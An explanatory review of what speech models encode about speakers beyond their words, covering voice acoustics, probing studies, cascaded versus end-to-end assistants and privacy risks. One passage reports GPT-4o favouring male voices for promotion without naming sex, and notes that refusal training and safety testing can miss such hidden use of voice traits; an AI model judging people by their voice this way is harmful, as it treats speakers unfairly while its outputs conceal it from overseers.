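# What speech models encode about speakers beyond their words

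## What a voice carries and how speech models take it in

Speech models are neural networks that turn recordings of people talking into outputs such as transcripts, translations or spoken replies. Dictation software, call-centre systems and voice assistants such as ChatGPT Voice run on them. Their developers mostly want the words, but a recording also carries traces of the person talking, such as sex, age, accent, mood and sometimes illness. These are called speaker traits, a general term for anything about the speaker other than the words. Much of this information can remain inside a model that wasn't built to detect it.

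### How a voice gets its sound

Air from the lungs makes the two vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. An adult man's folds typically open and close around 120 times a second and an adult woman's around 200, and listeners hear this rate as pitch. The sound then passes through the throat, mouth and nose, which damp some frequencies and strengthen others, called resonances or formants. Moving the tongue and lips shifts the formants, which changes one vowel into another. The range in which the formants move depends on the length of the whole passage, which varies with the speaker's body, so a child and a grown man can say the same "ah" with quite different formants.

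Voices differ by habit as well as anatomy. People pick up from family and region when to pause, which syllables to stretch and how far to raise their pitch at the end of a question, and these habits make up much of an accent. Anger or fear tightens the muscles around the larynx, which tends to raise the pitch and quicken the pace. Illness often alters voice quality, meaning how breathy, rough or strained a voice sounds. A cold, for example, swells the vocal folds so that they close badly, making the voice low and hoarse. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and flatter. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) points out that these bodily and behavioural influences combine into differences that software can measure as physical quantities.

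Reasoning from the sound to the person is harder. A low, slow voice may belong to a large man, a tired one or one with a cold, and a short recording may not be enough to tell which. Software that infers a trait from a voice relies on patterns across many speakers, and it can be wrong about any one of them.

### Who may learn what

*Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2025), a broad survey of privacy in speech, divides what a spoken message contains into target information, which the purpose of the exchange requires, and side information, which is everything else. The same information can fall into either category depending on the task. When a voice assistant sets a timer, the words are the target information, but when a clinic screens speech for disease, the signs of illness are the target and the words may be private side information.

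He also grades the private information in speech by how long it lasts and how far the speaker controls it. Physical characteristics are lasting and outside the speaker's control. A passing illness also affects the voice in ways the speaker cannot control. Emotions fall in between, since people can partly mask them. Duration matters because lasting information can help identify a person. For example, a general tendency to show temper can help identify someone in a way that one day's bad temper cannot. A recording can also reveal the room and the make of the microphone.

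A combination of traits can identify a person even without a voiceprint, the numerical summary of a voice that software uses to recognise the speaker. An age, a postcode and a job title, for example, can together point to one employee. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) compared speakers by sets of attributes and found that the sets software inferred from speech still posed a privacy risk, although some of the inferences were wrong.

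Several parties can end up with this information. A cloud service receives the request legitimately but may then extract more from the audio than the user expected, or pass it to an advertiser. A device may mistake a stray sound for its wake word and upload a private conversation. Another person may gain access to a stored recording through the same cloud service, or may share the smart speaker. Bäckström defines the intended recipient as trusted with side information and classes any unwelcome use of it as an undesirable service. This definition matters for voice assistants because the intended recipient is the company, and people dispute what the company does with the voice data.

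Bäckström's examples of harm include insurers who raise premiums on signs of depression and stalkers who match a voice on a work site to one on a dating app. Private conversations have leaked by accident, but deliberate profiling is less well documented. In Live Science's *Your own voice could be your biggest privacy threat*, Bäckström said he had not heard of anyone being caught doing it, and did not know whether that was because nobody had done it or because nobody had looked. He would like services to explain the privacy risk in terms people understand. In an article from Aalto University, he gives the example of a notice saying that a company could narrow a speaker down to about a thousand people for ten euros.

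### One sentence through two designs

Suppose a woman with a heavy cold and a Scottish accent says to her phone, "Um, could you move my appointment to Friday?" The microphone turns the sound into a series of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 a second for speech models. How the assistant processes them depends on how the company has built it.

A cascaded assistant transcribes speech first and gives the language model only the text. The transcribing model's speech encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, called hidden states, layer by layer. Its decoder then writes "Could you move my appointment to Friday?" piece by piece. The language model composes a reply to that line, and a third model reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's original voice feature worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), and so did early versions of Alexa and Siri. The cold and the accent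 are still present in the encoder's hidden states, but the decoder leaves them out of the text.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measured that loss with a benchmark of decisions that the sound of a voice ought to change. It tested a words-only cascade that joined Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, to a text-only language model. On 206 test conditions in which the voice carried a relevant cue, the cascade's results from audio and from a transcript differed by 0.01, well within the margin of error. When the researchers added written tags for emotion and background sounds, the difference rose to 0.06, and the margin of error around it just reached zero. A cascade can therefore pass on a little of the voice if its builders write that information into the text.

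An end-to-end assistant has no such step, so its language model receives a representation of the sound itself. A layer called the projector converts the encoder's hidden states into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, which serves as the decoder, takes in the converted sound alongside its written instructions and generates an answer. The woman's hoarseness can reach the language model because no stage has to remove it.

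*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes an end-to-end system and a cascade that a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built for a speech-translation competition. The end-to-end system gives Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a prompt with a slot for audio. For the cascade, the team replaced the slot with the word "Transcript:" and the recogniser's text, and kept the instructions around it in the same format.

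End-to-end design lets information about the voice reach the language model but doesn't guarantee that all of it does. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced speaking style through four end-to-end models. Small classifiers could identify the style from the late layers of the encoder with roughly 82 to 85 percent accuracy. The projector rearranged the style information but did not remove it. The information lasted in one decoder, faded in another and collapsed in a third.

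The large commercial assistants have moved towards taking in sound directly. OpenAI made the change with GPT-4o, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that a single neural network processes all of the model's inputs and outputs. ChatGPT's current Live option runs on GPT-Live-1.1, which can take in speech while producing its own. OpenAI will retire the older Advanced option and the cascaded Standard option on 11 December 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Voice* help page. Google released its own new voice model, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December (Li and Crew, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, 2026).

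One product can mix the two designs. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that in GPT-Live, audio streams into the voice model, which passes harder requests to a separate frontier model that runs outside the audio path. A cascade that runs in the cloud also sends the company the recording. OpenAI deletes Standard audio once transcription is complete, unless the user has chosen to share it for training, but keeps Live clips for 30 days.

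### Why training on words need not discard the voice

A model trained only to transcribe doesn't have to learn to ignore who is speaking. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower an error score. If the score counts wrong words, a network that gets the words right has the same score whether or not its hidden states also contain the speaker's age.

Some information about the speaker also makes transcription easier. Formants depend on the size of the vocal tract, so one person's "bit" can resemble another person's "bet", and a network that accounts for the speaker's size can tell them apart more reliably. Speaker information can also help self-supervised models such as HuBERT and WavLM, which are trained on unlabelled recordings to predict hidden stretches of sound. A voice stays much the same from one second to the next, so its pitch and resonances can help the model predict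 the hidden parts.

Speech models have plenty of room to store all this. The basic version of HuBERT outputs fifty lists of 768 numbers for each second of sound, or 38,400 numbers, while a person speaking at an ordinary pace says two or three words. Bäckström describes the remedy for this extra capacity as an information bottleneck, a channel so narrow that only the intended message fits through. Engineers have to build one on purpose, but plain text is already a tight bottleneck, which is why the cascade loses the cold and the accent. Researchers measure how much of the voice remains in a given encoder by using probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a trait from the hidden states of a frozen model.

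### What a transcript still gives away

Text still carries information about the speaker, for example when she says "wee" for "small" or mentions her grandchildren. Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, compared how much different features of speech help to identify the speaker. The distribution of pitch helped least. Linguistic style, which a transcript largely preserves, helped more, the distribution of individual speech sounds more still, and the numerical voice summaries used for speaker recognition the most.

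A speaker's hesitations can also survive transcription. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) compared the output of two speech recognisers with two human transcripts of the same speech, one that kept the false starts and fillers and one that removed them. Nvidia's Canary had a word error rate of about 16 percent against the transcript with hesitations and 25 percent against the clean one, so its output kept a fair number of them. Whisper's figures were 20 and 22 percent, a much smaller gap. Whether the "um" in the request about Friday reaches the language model depends partly on which recogniser the company chose.

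### Readable, used and disclosed

A trait is readable in a model if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, used if it changes the model's output, and disclosed if the output names it. A trait can be readable but not used, or used but not disclosed, and the speaker's sex is a good example.

An assistant might answer everyone the same way even if a probe of its encoder can tell male from female voices almost perfectly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for sound in general. In the end-to-end models it examined, information from the audio was available but largely unused.

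A small experiment suggests that GPT-4o can use a speaker's sex without disclosing it. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked the model whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices (13 of 20) and 34.8 percent of the female ones (8 of 23). The model was told to answer only with a verdict, so its output never mentioned sex. With so few voices, the size of the gap is uncertain, and some variations of the scenario showed less bias or none. Every voice said the same words, so a cascade that transcribed them correctly would have had no difference to act on.

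OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to infer traits of this kind. Refusing limits what the model discloses, but it doesn't stop the model's judgments from depending on the speaker's voice. Some of the safety testing for GPT-Live has the same limit. OpenAI had testers try to make the model identify speakers and their sensitive traits, but a model could pass every such test and still give different advice to different voices.

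A model can also name a trait correctly from the words rather than the sound. When He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could recognise public figures by voice, they first removed every clip whose speaker the model could name from the transcript alone.

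## What classifiers can read from inside speech models

Researchers can test whether a trait is readable with little more than a published model, some labelled recordings and a probe. They have run such tests on dozens of speech models, and the scores often exceed 90 percent. The significance of these scores depends on the recordings, how the researchers split them for training and testing, and what a classifier could have scored without using the speech model.

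### How a probe works

To test whether HuBERT's hidden states contain the speaker's sex, a researcher can keep the model's weights unchanged and run it on several thousand clips from speakers whose sex is known. For each clip, she averages the lists of 768 numbers that one layer produces, so a ten-second recording gives one list instead of 500. Averaging loses the order of the sounds but keeps whatever stays constant through the clip, such as the speaker's usual pitch and resonances.

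Next she trains a small classifier on the averaged lists. The simplest type is linear. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the averaged list, w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. The classifier multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and answers "female" if the total is above zero and "male" if it is below. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels as often as possible. With more than two possible answers, the classifier keeps a set of weights for each and picks the answer with the highest score. Finally she tests it on clips that she left out of the training, and repeats the whole procedure for the other layers.

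The classifier, or probe, has to be small. A large network could work out the speaker's sex from almost any faithful description of the sound, so its success would be poor evidence that the speech model had already picked out that trait. But a very small probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complex form. Probe size can also change which model scores higher. *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) introduced a self-supervised speech model of the same name and compared it with WavLM at telling individual speech sounds apart. WavLM scored higher with a linear probe (86.1 percent to 82.8), but S-JEPA scored higher with a slightly larger one (88.0 to 87.5). *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from earlier work, the control task, which checks whether a probe has learned the task by itself rather than relying on information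 in the model.

### Eleven models and 1,327 speakers

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of 11 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM families. Each probe was a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units. The recordings came from TextrolSpeech, a corpus of more than 330 hours of English by 1,327 speakers, built for training speech synthesisers. The researchers trained each probe on 212,400 clips, chose the best layer for each trait on a validation set of 23,603, and measured accuracy on 200 test clips.

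They probed for the speaker's identity, sex (which most of these papers call gender) and emotion, with eight emotion labels. They also probed for pitch, tempo and energy, each classed as low, normal or high. For comparison, they ran the same probes on five models that other developers had trained only to recognise people by voice.

| Trait | WavLM-Large (%) | Range over the 11 self-supervised models (%) | Range over the 5 voice-recognition models (%) |
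|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 99.5 | 75.0–99.5 | 98.0–99.0 |
| Sex | 99.5 | 97.5–100.0 | 99.5–100.0 |
| Emotion | 94.0 | 88.5–94.0 | 84.5–93.0 |
| Pitch | 92.5 | 90.0–94.5 | 79.0–86.5 |
| Tempo | 86.0 | 83.0–89.5 | 67.5–71.5 |
| Energy | 72.0 | 67.0–75.0 | 63.5–67.0 |

The largest WavLM model identified speakers as well as specialised voice-recognition models did, although it wasn't trained for that task. The general-purpose models also kept much more information about pitch and tempo than the specialised ones. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can therefore recognise each speaker and get a fairly full description of how they talk.

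The test set has only 200 clips, so these scores are imprecise. Each clip counts for half a percentage point, and the smallest differences in the table, such as that between 99.5 and 100 percent on sex, come down to a single clip. By a standard calculation of sampling error, the true rate behind a score of 99.5 percent (199 out of 200) could be anywhere from about 97 percent to just under 100. For the emotion score of 188 out of 200, the range is roughly 90 to 96.5 percent. WavLM-Large's scores on the much larger validation set are less affected by sampling error and are close to its test results, at 98.7 percent for speaker, 99.4 for sex and 95.7 for emotion.

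A more serious problem is that the researchers drew the validation clips at random from the same pool as the training clips, so the same people appear in both. This is unavoidable when the task is to name the speaker, because a probe can only name people it was trained on. The test clips must also come largely from familiar speakers, since the probe named the speaker correctly in nearly all of them. But the overlap makes it easier to classify sex and emotion. A classifier that can tell 1,327 voices apart could memorise that voice number 512 belongs to a woman without learning anything that women's voices have in common. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the split may limit how far their results generalise.

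A speaker-separated test prevents this shortcut because no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, ran one on English clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. They scored their probes by macro-F1, which gives every group equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For Whisper, the probe scored 0.941 on sex (random guessing would give 0.5), 0.696 on five accents (0.190) and 0.397 on five age bands (0.199). Sex thus remains very easy to read from the voice of someone not heard in training, while accent is fairly easy and age can be read only roughly. Having the same speakers in both sets can distort results even more in studies of illness, which often have few patients.

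### Simpler ways to get the same score

The 94 percent on emotion should be compared with the score of a classifier that ignores the recording and always answers "neutral". Five collections of emotional speech supply only 16 percent of TextrolSpeech. The rest comes from LibriTTS, which consists of audiobooks, and VCTK, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Every clip from those two is labeled "neutral", however dramatic the reader, so always answering "neutral" would be right about 84 percent of the time on clips with the same mix. The WavLM-Large probe was wrong on 4.3 percent of the validation clips, against about 16 percent for the constant answer, so it removed nearly three quarters of the errors. The hidden states clearly help, but by much less than 94 percent suggests.

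Even that gain may come partly from a corpus effect, in which a probe succeeds by detecting differences between recording collections rather than the trait itself. The neutral and emotional clips mostly come from different collections, each with its own microphones, rooms and sentences. A probe that learns to recognise the collection can therefore separate most of the neutral clips from the rest without any information about mood. One result in the comparison of models fits this explanation. CAM++, a voice-recognition model trained only to tell people apart, supported an emotion score of 94.4 percent on the validation set, just over a percentage point below WavLM-Large. This result alone doesn't prove a corpus effect, because a voice summary does carry some emotion, but it would be surprising if the probes relied only on mood.

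Self-supervised speech models retain information about the recording itself. Ioannides and colleagues tested this with clips from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings in which one person reads each chapter but may read several chapters. They trained linear probes to identify which chapter a clip came from, so a probe had to distinguish between chapters read by the same person as well as recognise the reader. Probes identified the chapter 59.5 percent of the time from WavLM's final layer, 88.2 percent from HuBERT's and 93.2 percent from S-JEPA's. The researchers attribute the success to slight differences in delivery and recording between sessions, though the subject matter of each chapter might also have helped. WavLM may have kept less information about the session because its developers trained it to predict clean speech from noisy input.

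The same kind of trace could link two recordings made on the same evening in the same room, even if a person tried to keep them apart. It also means that when a trait and a recording session go together, for example when a laboratory recorded all its angry speech in one studio, a probe can score well by detecting the session instead of the trait.

Another check is to give the classifier an ordinary description of the sound instead of the hidden states. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification*, using recordings of British children aged 4 to 14. They described the sound with 26 standard measurements of its frequency content, of a kind engineers had used for decades before neural speech models. From these alone, a classifier told boys from girls with 87.6 percent accuracy. The best layer of the best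 wav2vec 2.0 model raised this to 94.6 percent, a difference of about nine clips in a test of 129. For age, in 11 one-year classes, accuracy rose from 80.9 to 84.3 percent. Most of what these probes read could therefore be recovered from the recording with older software. This makes little difference for privacy, because the information is exposed however simple the tool that extracts it. But it does make a probe's score a poor measure of what the model has added.

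Some traits can be identified from a transcript's words or even its punctuation. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) compared probes of text-only models with probes of models that received speech. The text-only models could not recover the speaker's sex accurately, so the models given speech had to rely on the sound. But the text-only models also scored highly on intonation and emotion, because the transcripts in that dataset ended spoken questions with question marks and used typographic marks for emotional delivery. Without a text baseline, a reader would have attributed the speech models' high scores on these traits to the sound.

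### Acted and felt emotion

Another difficulty is that most of the emotional recordings are performances. In RAVDESS, a widely used set, 24 professional actors speak two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". According to *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), each actor spoke the sentences neutrally and as if calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised or disgusted. Each clip's label is the emotion the actor was told to express.

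IEMOCAP, the most popular corpus, has a different kind of label, which records the emotions observers perceived. Ten actors played out scripted and improvised scenes, mostly about romantic relationships. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), raters then watched the clips and chose emotions from a list of ten. Neither kind of label measures what the speaker felt, and in both cases the speaker was usually trying to make an emotion obvious. People outside a studio often try to hide their emotions, so a customer who is furious with a call centre may speak quietly and politely.

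Researchers can measure some of the difference between performed and everyday emotion. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting synthetic speech, draws on ESD, an acted corpus that is also part of TextrolSpeech, and MSP-Podcast, which contains spontaneous speech. The paper describes the spontaneous recordings as substantially different from the acted ones in rhythm, pitch and sound quality.

The field nevertheless relies heavily on acted speech. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a review of research on emotion recognition, found that four of the six most popular datasets consist of acted emotion, and that IEMOCAP made up almost 60 percent of the data used between 2016 and 2024. Acted speech might suit software for films or games, but only two of the 16 papers that used IEMOCAP alone gave entertainment as a purpose.

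A few newer corpora start from events with real consequences. *iMiGUE-Speech* (Kakouros, Kang and Chen, 2026) contains interviews with players whose matches had just ended, so the score shows whether a speaker had reason to be pleased. That is a better basis for an emotion label than a director's instruction, although players can be relieved after losing or exhausted after winning.

The choice of corpus also affects the scores. Ioannides and colleagues list WavLM-Large, whose probe scored 94.0 percent on TextrolSpeech, at 70.6 percent on the emotion test in SUPERB, a public set of benchmarks for speech models. That test uses IEMOCAP, which has its own weakness because its speech is acted. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one problem, but a company could not honestly advertise 94.0 percent as the rate at which its software detects how customers feel.

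### A model trained to transcribe and translate

Self-supervised models learn from sound alone, so it is not very surprising that they keep information about the voice. It is more surprising in Whisper, which OpenAI trained only to transcribe and translate speech. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict a speaker's sex from each layer of the encoder in Whisper's large version, using 2,000 LibriSpeech clips for training and 500 for testing. Accuracy rose from 55.5 percent at the start of the encoder, which is close to chance, to 94.6 percent at layer 25 of 32. The test clips came from a part of LibriSpeech whose readers do not appear in its other parts, so the probes were probably tested on speakers they had not been trained on.

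For accent, Glazer and colleagues used recordings in four varieties of English, from New Zealand, the Welsh valleys, South Africa and India. Their probe was 97.0 percent accurate at layer 22, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A table in the paper's appendix makes that figure look doubtful. It lists overall accuracy of 79.0 percent at layer 20 and 82.5 percent at layer 25, and it would be odd for accuracy to rise 18 points and fall 14 within five layers. The two results may come from different tests, because the table's scores for individual accents are all even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 test clips per accent, whereas the main text gives a test set of 337 clips. About 80 percent is the more cautious estimate, and it is still far above chance. Glazer and colleagues do not say whether they used different speakers for training and testing.

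A probe of Whisper's encoder also distinguished clean recordings from noisy ones 90.0 percent of the time, so the encoder carries information about the room as well as the speaker.

Qwen2-Audio, a model from Alibaba that answers written and spoken questions about sound, passes hidden states from an unaltered copy of the same Whisper encoder to a language model. When Glazer and colleagues asked it for the speaker's sex, it was right 87.8 percent of the time. The probe was right 94.6 percent of the time on the hidden states that the language model receives, so the model's answers did not reflect all the information about sex in those states. The researchers compare this with similar findings for text models.

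The comparison favours the probe somewhat. It had trained on 2,000 labelled examples of exactly this task, and the researchers reported the result from its best layer, while Qwen2-Audio answered a question put in words. Some of the 6.8-point gap may come from the probe's training rather than from Qwen2-Audio lacking access to the information. If an auditor asks an assistant about a trait and gets poor answers, the trait may still be readable one step earlier in the model, where a developer could train a better classifier in an afternoon.

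Glazer and colleagues accidentally found a clue to where Qwen2-Audio learned about emotion. When they sent hidden states from the middle of the encoder straight to the language model, skipping the later layers, the language model often wrote stock sentences unrelated to the recording. "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in 390 of 400 files, across English, Spanish and Chinese speech. The researchers suspect that the sentence comes from RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech recorded by actors in a studio. If so, the model could do well on a RAVDESS test partly from memory, and some of what it learned about angry or frightened voices came from acted speech.

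### How much of the voice transcription training removes

Whisper's results show that a model trained on transcripts still encodes voice information. They do not show how much such training removes, because there is no version of Whisper without it. Shen and colleagues could compare models with and without this training by using wav2vec 2.0, which has a self-supervised version and one that its developers trained further to transcribe. Shen's team also trained a third version to identify speakers.

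They began by applying ordinary probes to single 20-millisecond frames, without averaging. In the self-supervised version, a probe could identify the speaker from one frame of the final layer with 94.5 percent accuracy, out of roughly 250 people. Always guessing the most common speaker would have been right about 0.4 percent of the time. Using conventional acoustic measurements of a single frame, including pitch and formants, the researchers identified the speaker only 6.1 percent of the time. Such a short slice of sound contains little information about its speaker, so the network must gather information about the voice from the rest of the recording and encode it in every frame.

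In the version trained to transcribe, speakers became harder to identify towards the later layers. This is expected, because that training rewards a network for treating a word the same way whoever says it. Speaker identification accuracy still stayed above the baseline in every layer.

An accuracy figure can't tell a researcher how large a part the voice plays in the hidden states, and it is not possible to compare a score for naming 250 speakers with one for naming 40 speech sounds. Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure and called the result an encoding probe. An ordinary probe predicts a trait from the hidden states. The encoding probe predicts the hidden states from a set of known facts: who is speaking, which speech sound is under way, acoustic measurements, the word and its grammar. The measure of failure is the unexplained variance,

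UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

which is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the prediction misses. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a useless one. The researchers then take away one kind of fact, fit the prediction again and see how far the unexplained share rises.

Suppose that all the facts together leave 40 percent of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. If that figure rises to 42 percent when the speaker's identity is left out and to 50 percent when the speech sounds are left out, the speech sounds account for far more of the variation than the speaker does. Because the other facts stay in the prediction, this method also avoids attributing to a trait what a correlated fact explains.

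By this measure, the speaker's identity contributed less than either the acoustics or the speech sounds, even in the self-supervised version, and less still in the version trained to transcribe. The pattern held in HuBERT and in larger models. In the version trained to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost only the speaker's identity.

The exact ranking may be unreliable because a feature described with more numbers can explain more of the hidden states for that reason alone. Cutting the description of words from 100 numbers to 25 reduced its contribution to 57 percent of the original on average. Comparing the same feature across two models is safer, and the finding about transcription is based on that comparison. The ranking may also depend on the recordings, which were all audiobooks.

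The two kinds of probe lead to different conclusions about privacy. A company can use the encoding probe to learn what its model mostly does. But the small share doesn't show that speakers would be safe from identification if someone obtained the hidden states, since a minor part of those states was enough to identify one person among about 250.

### Early layers and late layers

The layer where a trait is easiest to read depends on the trait and the model. Chiu and colleagues found pitch most readable in the first few layers of every model and tempo much deeper, while emotion was about equally readable throughout. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026), which used linear probes on several of the same models, also found pitch clearest in the early layers, along with speaker identity. Speech sounds were clearest in the middle layers.

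Speaker information sometimes fades in a speech model's middle layers and returns in later ones, whereas textbook accounts hold that the model gradually exchanges the voice for the words. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, classifiers reading the self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 identified speakers with about 70 percent accuracy at layer 3, about 46 percent at layer 6, and 94.5 percent at the last layer. Chiu and colleagues also saw several larger models lose speaker information at middle depth and regain it later. In Whisper, classifiers could read the speaker's sex best near the end of the encoder, and they still identified accent with 78.5 percent accuracy in the last layer that Glazer and colleagues list.

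This matters for end-to-end assistants because they generally take their input from the end of the encoder, and a developer can't assume that information about the voice has faded by then. Testing one layer also can't show that a model holds no speaker information. The S-JEPA paper probed only the final layers, and WavLM identified speakers with 91.1 percent accuracy, compared with 99.1 percent for HuBERT. Chiu and colleagues chose the best layer for each model of the same base size, with many more speakers to tell apart, and WavLM scored 80.5 percent to HuBERT's 75.0.

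### Directions for the voice and directions for the words

Probes show that a trait is present, and geometry can show how a model arranges it. If each clip's averaged hidden state is a list of 1,024 numbers, the clip can be treated as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. Thousands of clips form a cloud of points, and some directions through the cloud may correspond to traits.

*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) looked for such directions without specifying in advance what they should represent. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the clips' representations differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. In the sixth layer of WavLM-Large, the first direction, where clips differ most, tracked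 pitch, the speaker's sex and jitter, the small irregularity in pitch from one cycle of the vocal folds to the next. The second direction tracked loudness and speaking rate, and later ones tracked particular formants.

They then tested the directions by changing them. For each frame x of a recording they computed

x′ = x + α·σ·v

where v is the direction, σ is how widely the clips normally spread along it, and α sets how far to move. A separate program called a vocoder turned the altered frames back into sound. Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch to anywhere between 100 and 300 hertz, roughly from a low male voice to a high female one. Loudness shifted by only 5 decibels over that whole range, whereas the second direction could move it from 40 to 70. So the researchers could change one trait and leave others nearly alone.

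Control over pitch stopped about four standard deviations from the average, and the lowest formant, jitter and two other measures of voice quality did not change systematically. The correlations also come from only 100 hand-picked clips of ten speakers. The vocoder is built to turn hidden states into a voice, so it responds to whatever they contain. A speech recogniser or an assistant given the same altered frames might respond differently or not at all.

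Speech models represent words and speakers along largely separate directions. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, examined four wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They averaged all the frames from each of 40 speakers and ran principal component analysis on the averages to find the speaker subspace, the set of directions in which the speakers differ. They did the same for speech sounds.

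Then the researchers measured how much the speaker and speech-sound subspaces overlap. If speakers differed only along a north–south line and speech sounds only along an east–west line, deleting every north–south difference would leave the differences between sounds untouched. Such subspaces are orthogonal, or at right angles. The measure, cumulative residual variance, is the share of the variation in one subspace that remains after deleting the other, so it equals 1 when the two are fully orthogonal. It was close to 1 in all four models, including when a model processed speech in a language it had never trained on. It was also higher than in an untrained network with random internal numbers.

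Training language made no consistent difference to how well probes could identify speakers either. Gubian and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same speakers, so the probes measure recognition of familiar voices. Still, a model trained on Mandarin recordings could evidently retain information identifying a French speaker about as well as a model trained on French.

The tone and speaker subspaces were also mostly separate, but less so than those for speech sounds and speakers. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, a syllable's pitch helps determine which word it is, while a voice's average pitch helps identify the speaker. Gubian and colleagues think the models tend to place two kinds of information at right angles when they vary independently in the recordings, as a speaker's identity and the sound they are making usually do. If that is right, the words and the voice are separate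 enough for engineers to try deleting the speaker subspace and keeping the rest.

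## Whether models use the voice information they hold

A model that stores the words and the voice along separate directions can answer from the words alone. A probe can't detect this, because it is trained to predict the speaker trait, while the model's later layers were already trained for another purpose and may not use the trait at all. To find out whether a model uses a trait, researchers have to study its answers, or change its hidden states and see whether the answers change.

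### Readable information that cannot reach the answer

Suppose a researcher plays a clip to an end-to-end model and asks it to choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. In its last step, the model scores each option much as a linear probe would, by multiplying its final hidden state x, a list of several thousand numbers, by a fixed list of weights for that option (w_1 to w_4). It picks the highest-scoring option, so only the differences between scores matter. Four scores have three independent differences, and each depends on x along a single direction, such as w_1 − w_4. A change in x that is perpendicular to all three directions can't alter the ranking. The hidden state may therefore encode emotion clearly in its thousands of other dimensions, where a probe can detect it, without that information affecting the choice.

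*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used two collections of acted emotional speech to measure how much information about emotion five open models hold but fail to use. The models' answers were right 47.4 percent of the time on average. A linear probe of the hidden state that produced each answer was right 75.2 percent of the time when tested on speakers it was not trained on. Part of the gap arose because the models favoured certain options whatever the clip. When the researchers estimated this preference from unlabelled clips and corrected for it, accuracy rose by 1 to 14 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and collection.

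They then tested whether the emotion information outside the answer directions affected the model's answers. They took pairs of clips in which one speaker said the same sentence with different emotions, and copied part of one clip's hidden state into the other. Copying the part along the answer directions changed up to 36 more answers per hundred than copying random directions did. Copying the four directions outside them that best predicted emotion changed at most two more per hundred than random directions. The test could miss information spread over many directions, but those four were enough for a probe to identify emotion in speakers it had not been trained on.

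### Following speaking style through four models

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Bhuvan Koduru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University traced speaking style from the encoder to the answer. They used Expresso, a set of recordings in which four speakers say the same sentences in different styles, so only the delivery distinguishes one style from another. The seven styles were confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The researchers tested each probe on a speaker it hadn't been trained on, and guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

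| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer (%) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Probe, first layer after the encoder and projector (%) | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Probe, last layer (%) | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Tone named correctly in the answer (%) | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |
| Leakage ratio | 0.977 | 0.272 | 0.844 |
| Leakage ratio with sentences grouped by topic | 0.787 | 0.020 | 0.318 |

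The fourth model, Whisper, has no language model to question, so the researchers probed only its encoder. Chroma, a spoken-dialogue model from FlashLabs, has no separate projector.

In Qwen2-Audio, the projector multiplies each list of 1,280 numbers from the encoder by a table of weights to make a list of 4,096. This stretched and rotated the clips' representations so much that a standard measure of similarity between styles fell from about 0.95 to 0.60. But this kind of multiplication can keep separate points separate, and a new probe could still distinguish the styles nearly as well as before.

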